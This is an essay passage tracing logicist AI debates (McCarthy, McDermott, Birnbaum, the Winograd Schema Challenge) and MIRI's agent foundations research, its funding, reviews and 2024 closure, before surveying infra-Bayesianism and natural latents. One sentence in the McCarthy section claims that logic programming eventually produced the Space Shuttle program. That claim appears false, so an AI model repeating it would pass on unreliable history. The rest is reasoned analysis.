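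Another defence relies on a metatheory, a second theory that describes how to use the facts in the first theory. For example, a program might use it to try axioms about liquids before axioms about furniture. McDermott replied that a useful metatheory would need so much detail about each problem that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". McCarthy did not count this as a defence either, because the first theory has to be right as well.

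The fifth defence, which McCarthy's notes call "deducto-technology", is based on the success of logic programming in languages such as Prolog. McCarthy considered this a good clue but thought intelligent programs would need more logic than Prolog could offer. In a passage he commented out but left in the file, he conceded McDermott's point that people often mistake logic programming for logic.

The last defence was non-monotonic logic. McDermott's two complaints about it were the shooting problem and that it was uncomputable. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that searches long enough will find a proof of any conclusion that follows. But a default rule in non-monotonic logic applies only if nothing contradicts it, and no program can establish this in every case.

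McCarthy answered only the first complaint. He wrote that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem, and that Lifschitz's latest version was as simple as anyone could ask and translated directly into logic programming. He added that McDermott might "be lucky" and find a problem that took years to solve, but the logicists would keep at it. Such a small puzzle was easy to solve, but McCarthy was right to stress the link with logic programming, since that work eventually produced the Space Shuttle program.

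He also conceded that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, that nobody yet had a formalism general enough to write down what people know, and that even the formal theories of toy worlds had serious unsolved problems. He thought an adequate theory of everyday physics would take years and probably "a touch of genius". But he denied that any of this was a reason to stop. He argued that critics could beat the logicists only if they could "think of a different way of doing things that is a lot better", and he bet that anyone who tried would end up reintroducing most of logic.

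Scientists often keep a flawed theory until they have a better one, and Lakatos would have approved of this. But the lack of a rival is not evidence that a method will eventually work. Language models now meet McCarthy's condition for many everyday questions, and their developers built them without reintroducing axioms and deduction, so he seems to have lost the bet, though only after several decades.

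A second file from the same day, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, has a better answer to McDermott's main claim, that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". It replies that this does not matter if deduction can usefully do the same job. A person who has never studied geometry may see at a glance that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but a machine can deduce it. Similarly, a programmer who saw from reading some code that it tested for prime numbers was not making a deduction until somebody invented a formal semantics for the programming language. This answers anyone who thinks machines must reason as people do. But someone has to try a deduction in a program to show that it is useful for everyday reasoning, which is what McDermott was asking for.

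### Complaints from both sides

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott but thought he need not be so disappointed. He saw reasoning as an activity, so an agent has to choose which inferences are worth making. From ten unrelated facts, for example, a program can validly deduce 1,013 statements that join two or more of them with "and", and nearly all are useless. The facts alone do not show which to prefer. Doyle wrote that two agents with the same beliefs might be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations.

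Doyle therefore reinterpreted default rules as preferences for making certain assumptions, and held that they are easy to compute in this form. He wanted to keep the logicist habit of writing a specification before a program, but to include preferences and plans as well as facts. This is a sensible compromise, and other programmers can check such a specification more easily than code. But it does not provide the missing test, because a specification can be careful and still state the wrong preferences.

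Bobrow and Stefik, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, compared McDermott to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasons for not believing. In their view, logic can show that each step in a line of reasoning is sound, but it does not generate possible plans or identify the best one. They also thought McDermott was wrong to treat programming as the unprincipled alternative, because programmers can study methods of search and find out what kinds of knowledge each can use.

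Bobrow and Stefik objected mainly to writing down the knowledge first. They had found in building expert systems that textbooks leave out much of what an expert knows, and that the expert may find it too obvious to mention until he or she watches a program do something stupid. They wanted researchers to alternate between writing knowledge down and testing it in use, and called the armchair method a retreat to "Aristotelian science at its worst".

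In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft commentary, Hewitt (1986) argued that all six defences concern what deduction leaves out and none deals with contradictions. His example was the safety of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on a particular day. One small model might imply that the plant was safe and another that it was not, and logic cannot determine which to believe. People settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation. Hewitt still valued deduction within a single model, partly because anyone can check a proof later without knowing how its author found it.

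A logicist could answer that engineers settle many such conflicts by measuring rather than negotiating. But measuring also takes them outside the axioms, so Hewitt's point about the limits of deduction still holds.

*On McDermott's First Critique* (Israel, 1987) opens with a joke about disillusioned Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than people born conservative. Israel thought McDermott was too reasonable to be the equivalent among former logicists, though he added "still…".

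### Birnbaum on knowledge without a use

The dispute continued at a workshop at MIT in June 1987, where Nils Nilsson of Stanford defended the logical approach. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1987) asked what it means for a machine to believe that all boxes are green. Storing a formula that contains the words "Box" and "Green" is not enough, since the machine would behave identically if the designer had called them "G011" and "G023". He answered that the designer imagines a world of objects and relations, the intended model, and writes sentences that are true in it. The machine's beliefs are then those sentences, understood as the designer's best guess about the world.

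Nilsson admitted that nobody yet knew how far a machine could rely on such sentences and still run efficiently. He also wrote that designers should revise any guesses that make the machine perform badly. That is a good external check, but only designers who have built a machine can use it.

Lawrence Birnbaum of Northwestern University replied to Nilsson at length in *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991). He began by crediting the logicists with making AI researchers pay attention to what a program knows as well as how it works, and with largely winning the argument for storing knowledge as explicit statements. Logic's means of expressing "not", "or", "all" and "some" seemed indispensable to him. He called Hayes's manifesto persuasive and historically important, but noted that researchers with no special loyalty to logic had made some of the same points.

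McDermott complained that logicists wanted to describe knowledge without any regard to its use. A theory of liquids built for a task can be judged by how well it serves that task. If it has no task, theorists can still ask whether the axioms are consistent, which models they have, and whether a method of inference finds everything that follows from them. These questions have precise answers, but they arise inside the formalism, so this is a clear example of research drifting from its motivating problems.

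Birnbaum found evidence of this in a passage by Peter Patel-Schneider about programs that must answer in a reasonable time. No procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic, so a simple remedy is to stop the search after a fixed number of steps. Patel-Schneider objected that such a program has no adequate semantics, because the only complete description of its answers is a description of what the program does. Birnbaum thought this reversed the priorities, since the first question about a reasoning program is how well it does its job. One passage cannot show how common the attitude was, but Birnbaum also cited Hector Levesque, who had dismissed similar shortcuts as "pseudo-solutions" because they could not guarantee a right answer, although people cannot guarantee one either.

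There were also technical problems. A set of sentences that contradict each other has no model, so on Nilsson's account it has no meaning. Any conclusion also follows from it. If a program believes both that a shop is open and that it is not, it can deduce from the first belief that either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese, and then from the second that the moon is made of cheese. Most people have some conflicting beliefs but do not reason like this. McCarthy's solution, as Birnbaum understood it, was to add an exception to every belief and assume as few exceptions as possible. Birnbaum replied that this restored consistency but made it too hard to tell what the beliefs implied. The shooting problem had shown that experts could misjudge what follows from three or four such beliefs, so they could hardly know what followed from thousands.

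Logic also doesn't capture everything that makes a description useful. When Cordell Green tried his early theorem prover on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and on writing a sorting program, its success depended critically on how he worded the axioms. The program might solve a problem with one wording and fail with a logically equivalent one, a difference that a theorist who judges axioms only by what follows from them would miss.

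Birnbaum was less fair about the shooting problem. He thought the solutions looked plausible only in technical language, and that plain English would have exposed their faults. People prefer to assume events with known causes, but how strongly depends on how much they may have missed. If everyone leaves the room for twenty minutes, people are less sure that Fred will die, and if he survives the shot, they will suspect that somebody unloaded the gun while the room was empty. Birnbaum asked how the logicists could have missed this, but Lifschitz had not missed the main idea. His 1987 solution relied on causes, though it could not represent a gradual loss of confidence.

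Birnbaum advised starting with a rough theory, writing a preliminary program, and improving them together. He did not ask logicists to stop writing theories before programs. He even thought it was worth pretending that knowledge is independent of its use, because doing so had produced useful ideas.

### Later tests by logicists

Some logicists did look for harder tests. Ernest Davis posed the problem of explaining how a cook cracks an egg into a bowl, with variations such as what happens if the bowl is upside down or made of loose-leaf paper, or if the cook tries it with a coconut. In *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001), Leora Morgenstern argued that problems of this size were a better testing ground than toy stories like Fred's and would lead to reusable theories. The variations make it harder to adjust a theory to one answer, and someone other than the theorist chose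 them. But Morgenstern still worked out the axioms by hand, and a theorist could decide which variations to cover.

In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a much stricter test, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In a typical question, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program has to identify what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. They wanted questions that a program could not answer by looking up which words tend to occur together, and they expected that doing well would require knowledge and reasoning. The test measured only whether the answers were right, unlike the standard Levesque had applied in 1986.

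By 2019 language models were answering more than 90 per cent of the questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge correctly. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis, Morgenstern and three other researchers accepted that the models had beaten the test, but not that this proved they had common sense. It is fair to ask whether a test measured what its designers intended, although the researchers would have had more reason to ask before they knew the result. The challenge was still an external check, because a method its designers had not favoured was able to pass it.

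Levesque gave a broader diagnosis in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014). He thought AI suffered from "serial silver bulletism", in which researchers expect one method to solve everything and regard everyone who believed in the previous method as hopelessly naive. He counted both automated theorem proving and learning from large amounts of data among these methods. On his account, logicism is one episode in a general pattern of overconfidence, but this does not explain why learning from data went on to do so much better.

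### Formality, deduction or the missing test

The mathematics itself was probably not to blame. Birnbaum grouped logicism with connectionism, the study of neural networks, because researchers in both fields borrowed equations and theorems from outside AI and became hard for others to understand. Neural networks later led to language models that can answer questions about Fred. Connectionists used as much mathematics as logicists, but they also trained networks on data and measured the errors.

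Probability theory is just as formal, and it handles the soda cup well. Suppose someone leaves a full cup for an hour, with a 30 per cent chance that another person will drink it, a 1 per cent chance that someone will spill it, and otherwise it stays full. If the cup is later empty, the chance that someone drank it is 0.30/0.31, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose the carpet has a wet patch, which appears after 90 per cent of spills but only 1 per cent of the times when someone drinks the soda. The chance of a spill rises to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.003), or 75 per cent. The calculation reverses the earlier conclusion in light of new evidence and gives a degree of confidence, without treating the inference as a deduction. The numbers are invented, and finding realistic ones for thousands of everyday events would be a large task. But the example suggests that deduction was the wrong formal tool here,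 as McDermott had argued.

The lack of testing is harder to judge. Green's poor results had given logicists some early evidence from a working program, and the shooting problem showed that researchers could also find flaws on paper. Researchers who did build programs also failed to produce general common sense. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that read short stories, and Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, stored millions of facts and rules and ran programs on them. Both groups learned a good deal about particular tasks, but neither built a program that came close to matching what a child knows. More testing would not have been enough, although it might have led some logicists to change methods sooner.

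The two faults were connected. Logicists assumed that reasoning was mostly deduction, so they could treat a proof on paper as a test of their axioms and see no urgent need for a program. Without programs, they had fewer chances to discover that the assumption was false. McDermott's main contribution was to state the assumption openly so that others could argue about it.

McDermott's experience made him a good witness to what the field had failed to do, and McCarthy confirmed much of his account while arguing for the opposite conclusion. Since a critic and a defender agreed that nobody had a sufficiently general formalism, they were probably right. They disagreed about whether anyone would find one, and McDermott's experience is weaker evidence on that question because he knew only the methods people had tried. His prominent departure is also weak evidence of how many colleagues shared his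 doubts, since former believers are more likely to write critiques than people who are content. But anyone can check his soda cup example without relying on his authority.

McDermott kept at least one logicist idea. PDDL, the planning language he later helped to design, still lets people describe actions without knowing which program will use the description. Unlike the logicists' descriptions, though, these went to competing planners that had to find plans from them.

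## The case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

McDermott's complaint, that nobody can properly test a theory of reasoning until a program uses it, came up again thirty years later in arguments about MIRI. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They meant to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute concentrated on the dangers of such AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research, and in 2024 it closed its agent foundations team.

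### The argument for a theory of reasoning

Benya Fallenstein and Soares wrote MIRI's first technical agenda. In its introduction, reprinted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they argue that progress in AI will one day lead to machines at least as intelligent as people, unless a catastrophe prevents it. It is harder to say how mathematics would make such machines safe. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He reported in 2017 that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's research, and had fallen back on a simple one.

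In Dewey's version of the argument, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and many plausible systems will reach a point after which people can't correct them. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a machine should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Dewey concludes that they should work out such an account before they build the machine.

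Soares mostly accepted this summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He worried about decisions that look small early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that copy such text carelessly can overwrite other data, and attackers still exploit this. But Soares expected that a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work, or go wrong so obviously that its developers would not release it.

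MIRI's agenda concentrated on four problems:

- How should a system learn about a world that contains the computer it runs on?
- How should it make decisions when other agents can predict it or run copies of it?
- What probability should it give to a mathematical statement that it lacks the computing power to settle, such as that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7?
- How can it trust a successor more capable than itself, the problem that led to the Löbian obstacle?

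MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts by betting at these probabilities while risking only a limited loss.

Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and Soares wrote that they were not supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. That is a reasonable aim for deconfusion, but it leaves MIRI's researchers to judge whether they have become less confused.

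### The review of five papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy organized an unusually thorough outside assessment of MIRI's work because it had found the work especially difficult to evaluate. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous eighteen months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of unsettled mathematical statements, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The funder had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt (who later helped write the complaint about needless theorems in machine learning), and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also took part. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

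The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

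The advisers were more doubtful about the work's relevance than about its difficulty. They generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time for discussion. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress. If, for example, they had an 80 per cent chance of being unimpressed by substantial progress and a 95 per cent chance without it, someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of substantial progress only to about 46 per cent. But the same prediction implies that MIRI had no quick way to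 show a competent outsider that its work was succeeding.

Open Philanthropy considered granting $1.5 million a year for two years, but granted $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far. The funder had several reasons besides the five papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when very few others gave it attention, and it gave part of the money in recognition of the time that senior staff had spent on the review. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about the research.

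### Dewey's estimate

Dewey's 2017 assessment covered only the work on the four problems, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He gave this work about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI when advanced AI became possible, assuming that the work was highly mature and that people had done relatively little other alignment research. Once he allowed for other research, he lowered the figure to about 10 per cent.

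MIRI wanted something like a complete set of axioms for good reasoning. Dewey was sceptical mainly because he knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this made a much weaker case than MIRI's.

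Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the precedents of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose work gave later engineers the right tools for information, computation and probability. These precedents do not quite meet Dewey's objection, because none of them is a complete description of an AI system. They are still good examples of useful basic theory, and Dewey himself had cited Turing.

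Dewey also asked which failures work on the four problems would help prevent. MIRI replied that an open problem usually has no simple connection to a particular failure, and that a better general understanding of AI would help with many failures at once. That may well be true of basic research, but it also means that researchers can't judge whether a theorem has helped by looking at any single failure.

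Dewey said that attempts to apply early results to current systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his estimate. Such attempts would have provided the kind of external check that logicist AI had lacked. A failure would not have been decisive, though, because Soares did not expect the theories to be useful to practitioners yet.

Dewey halved his estimate because another approach looked more promising to him. Developers might train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, so that it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of approved steps. If this worked, MIRI's theory would add little. He also expected that if the lack of a theory was dangerous, some early systems would fail in ways that showed one was needed. He admitted that certain failures might not appear until a system was already very powerful, and those failures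 gave MIRI its best reason to start early.

Dewey also counted the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers against MIRI. He gave particular weight to the views of the technical advisers, whom he considered some of the best-qualified outsiders. But he offered MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample, since few professional philosophers had taken it up even though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy.

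A 10 per cent chance of significantly helping with a possible catastrophe is still worth a lot. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size and wanted the research to continue, partly because other funders would probably neglect it.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier yearly amount. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains the decision. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

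The review did not persuade everyone, and on balance the technical advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. However, it now had a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is compatible with Dewey's 10 per cent, and it can justify a large grant. But nobody had yet used logical induction to improve a real system, so the grant does not show that the research had passed Dewey's test.

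### The private research of 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI started a new set of projects based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments that reduce error) that would be transparent from the start. They also planned to write software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions and revise them quickly.

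Birnbaum had similarly advised the logicists to develop a rough theory and a preliminary program together. Soares expected the new work would also let MIRI use good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI continued the older research alongside the new work.

MIRI decided to keep most new results private. Soares feared that a better understanding of AI might help others build dangerous systems sooner. Researchers had also noticed that they avoided certain ideas when they might have to publish them. Finally, Soares doubted that half-formed ideas would help outsiders much. He argued that few physicists needed to read Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into equations.

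But Maxwell could do this only because he had read Faraday's work. Soares acknowledged that secrecy had drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty for donors in judging the research. He also said he had solved the original version of the problem of agents that trust their successors, and promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Readers could not check this claim without the paper. The programs gave MIRI's staff a new way to find mistakes, but secrecy removed most outside criticism.

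### What failed in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares states that the mostly private research begun in 2017, including its search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the research directions it had described in 2018, after making less concrete progress than it expected.

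MIRI was still publishing work on agent foundations, although many readers took its update as the end of that research. In the same update, MIRI presented Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year.

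| Work | When it was MIRI's main priority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | From 2013 until about 2017 | Continued on a smaller scale until MIRI closed the team in 2024 |
| New research, mostly private | 2017 to 2020 | Soares said it had largely failed, and MIRI scaled it back |
| Policy and communications | Since 2023 | Still ahead of research when MIRI announced its strategy in 2024 |

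Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought that he and his colleagues might have carried it out badly, that the subject might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. A shortage of money probably does not explain the failure, since MIRI's spending had grown from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

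### The end of the agent foundations team

At the beginning of 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than they expected. According to a dissenting note in the announcement, research was still what MIRI did best in the long run, and MIRI should concentrate on work that could support regulation.

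The change led MIRI to eliminate its agent foundations team. Abram Demski, who had worked on the team for years, reported this in August 2024 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a little over a month after losing the job. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided to part ways.

One commenter found this puzzling, because if governments did halt AI, researchers would need to use the extra time for something, and this team was working on problems that MIRI had long called essential. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The leaders probably had doubts beyond the speed of the research, since a plan to gain time should have made slow research more attractive.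 They may also have wanted an organization with a single purpose.

### Irrelevant, too slow or badly run

If the questions were irrelevant, better mathematicians with more time would not have helped. The advisers' warning about deep learning supports the view that they were irrelevant, since deep learning did become the main route to powerful AI. Vladimir Slepnev, an early contributor to the field, also supports this view. In a comment on a 2026 retrospective, Slepnev called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection between it and aligning the AI now being developed. This testimony is more persuasive than a rival's would be because Slepnev still loves the work and dislikes people overselling it.

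But the fact that others built powerful AI without MIRI's theories does not by itself show that the theories were irrelevant. Soares wrote in 2018 that people could reach human-level AI by trial and error without understanding what they were doing, as evolution had. MIRI claimed that they could not make such a system safe that way. Progress in capability alone does not bear on that claim, but evidence about whether today's methods keep working on much more capable systems would.

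The second explanation, that the work was sound but too slow, is close to the one MIRI's leaders gave. In late 2023 most of the institute's researchers answered a poll about when human-level AI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. If the median wait for a use is 50 years, as in the earlier example, the chance of a use within nine years is about 12 per cent, so a sound theory could easily come too late. But this explanation assumes the research was going in the right direction, and MIRI never had a good measure of how far it still had to go. A field that has drifted from its problem will also look slow to anyone waiting for a solution.

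Kosoy gives the most detailed case for the third explanation, poor management and poor choice of methods. In Kosoy's account, MIRI made important progress but could have made much more, because it was badly organized and its researchers listened too much to one another and to the founders. Kosoy also says that hubris led MIRI to neglect earlier research in fields such as learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and that outside reviewers had raised this problem in 2016.

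Kosoy also accused MIRI of "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", which presumably means choosing problems to suit its tools instead of finding tools to suit its problem. If so, this repeats the streetlight criticism, but from someone who shares the institute's aims. Kosoy had received money from MIRI and had felt uncomfortable criticizing it earlier, although nobody there had asked for silence. Kosoy is not neutral, since Kosoy's own programme relies on learning theory. But Open Philanthropy had independently complained in 2016 that MIRI had little contact with universities and very little practical experience of machine learning.

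This explanation overlaps with the others. People who know little about machine learning are more likely to choose questions that don't apply to it, and rediscovering known results slows research.

### The case for continuing

Richard Ngo (2026), in *What Just Happened*, puts much of the blame on funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on AI safety, while university groups received almost $10 million and OpenAI received $30 million. Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy was following conventional prestige, and that Dewey had deferred to the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously.

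The second part of that charge is not quite fair to Dewey. He relied most on the four technical advisers, who did take the danger seriously, and one of them, Christiano, had worked with MIRI. The grants also cannot explain why the private research failed, because MIRI had plenty of money by 2020. They may still have affected who entered the field, since young researchers could see where most of the jobs were.

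Ngo mainly defends agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for concepts as general as those of Newton or Darwin. People trying to make a new kind of mind safe need ideas that will still hold when the technology changes, and methods tuned to current models may stop working. A commenter objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a neat theory. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. This is a good reason not to rule out such a theory, but both examples are famous successes, and Ngo accepts that some subjects have remained messy.

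Ngo makes another argument, which holds even if the theory fails. A plan that begins by trying to understand intelligence does little damage if it goes wrong, whereas one that begins by building powerful systems may make the world more dangerous. Ngo now works in agent foundations and admits to having a stake in the argument, but had spent five years in AI safety dismissing agent foundations.

Some people at MIRI also remember the research as a success. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the employee Duncan Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Sabien said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. One would hope for deconfusion to influence discussion, but that influence is weaker evidence of relevance than a repaired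 system, since the people in those discussions mostly share MIRI's concepts already.

Another participant had asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs with their costs, and for the projects that MIRI considered justified failures. Sabien answered frankly that MIRI preferred the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, and that donors who wanted a specific product should give it less. Exploratory research needs some of that freedom, but this policy leaves donors with little to rely on besides their trust in the staff.

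The three explanations lead to different expectations about researchers who take up the same problems elsewhere.

| If MIRI's work was | Later researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | They can prove more theorems, but the theorems do not help with real systems, whatever methods they use |
| Sound but too slow | Partial results gradually begin to help, without any great change of method |
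| Badly run | Groups that draw on learning theory and test their ideas on working models progress much faster |

It may take years to tell these three explanations apart, partly because the successors have had little support. Several former members of the team applied for funding through a new network called AFFINE and received relatively small amounts. If they produce little, lack of money will be a fourth possible explanation.

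## Formal alignment agendas now under way

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, but other researchers are still looking for mathematical theories of safe AI. Four of their programmes are worth comparing because some are much closer than others to networks that people have trained. The questions adapted from Lakatos apply to each: has it solved an outsider's problem, predicted how an unfamiliar system behaves or ruled out a tempting design? If not, what stands in the way?

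### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy wants a theory of learning agents good enough to prove that a particular design will do what its user wants. One obstacle is that the usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. A machine much smaller than its world can't store a complete description of that world, so all of its hypotheses are false and the guarantees don't apply.

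Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, allows a hypothesis to leave some questions open. A hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

max over π of (min over P in K of E_P[U | π]),

where U is the agent's utility and E_P its expected value if P is correct.

Suppose an agent is guessing the digits of a long binary sequence. Every second digit is 0, and the rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A right guess earns one point, a wrong guess loses two, and passing scores zero. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" is the set of all distributions for which that is true. Guessing the other digits loses points in the worst case, so the agent guesses 0 for every second digit and passes on the rest. It averages half a point per digit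 whatever the complicated process does. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all specify every digit might become confident in a false one and lose points by acting on it.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the idea to a standard problem in learning theory, in which a gambler keeps choosing between slot machines without knowing how they pay. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a set of possible payout distributions, and an adversary may pick a different one every round. Regret is how far the gambler falls short of the best payoff that someone who knew the sets could have guaranteed. For certain classes of machines, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero, and for special cases proved limits on how much any other algorithm could improve on it. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, and in two of them improved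 on the best bounds other learning theorists had found. They set aside the question of whether a computer could run such a method in a reasonable time, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up.

These bounds are an external check, since other people had set the standard. Kosoy had faulted MIRI for neglecting learning theory, and this work avoids that mistake. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) adds some evidence from working programs, but an agent designed to maximize its worst result ought to do better on that measure. It would be more surprising if such agents also earned more reward on average in a world that none of their hypotheses fully described.

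The obvious criticism is that the rule is too pessimistic. Suppose slot machine A always pays 0.4 on average, while B's average may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The best guaranteed payoff is 0.4 a round. If B pays 0.9 for a thousand rounds, an ordinary learner could collect about 900, while an infra-Bayesian agent could stay with A, collect 400, and have no regret by this definition. A defender can answer that the agent should also consider the narrower hypothesis that B reliably pays 0.9. This works if the designers included that hypothesis, so choosing hypotheses is still a problem, though a milder one.

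Kosoy hopes that an extension of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, will let a machine identify its user as a computation running in the world and work out what that computation values. The original version of this extension had a stranger problem. Its agent could never prefer that a computation not take place, so it could not treat any experience as worse than none. Kosoy pointed this out, and it was useful to discover on paper, much as the shooting problem was for logicist AI.

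The programme has therefore solved problems in learning theory that outsiders posed. But a gambler learning which slot machine to play does not have to work out what anyone wants, so the results do not yet bear directly on whether an AI system will do what its user wants.

### Natural latents

People may also fail to control an AI because its concepts do not match theirs. If nothing inside a system corresponds to "honest", then a designer who tries to make it more honest by strengthening some internal variable may be strengthening something else. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when a concept in one mind is guaranteed to have a translation in another.

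Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both minds observe, and let Λ be a hidden variable that one of them uses to explain what it sees. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, or I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone, or H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here I measures shared information and H measures remaining uncertainty. In practice the conditions hold only approximately. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of a thousand tosses of the same bent coin. Given the coin's bias, one batch doesn't help predict the other, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.016 (one standard error). With ten tosses in each batch, the error is ten times as large and the bias is a much poorer natural latent.

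*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, considers two agents that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the first agent's Λ is a natural latent and the second agent's Γ satisfies mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ. Then Λ is a function of Γ. The proof for the exact case uses redundancy, which means that Λ can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Given Γ, these two copies of Λ are independent because X₁ and X₂ are. But the copies are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ is constant once Γ is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation from Γ to Λ.

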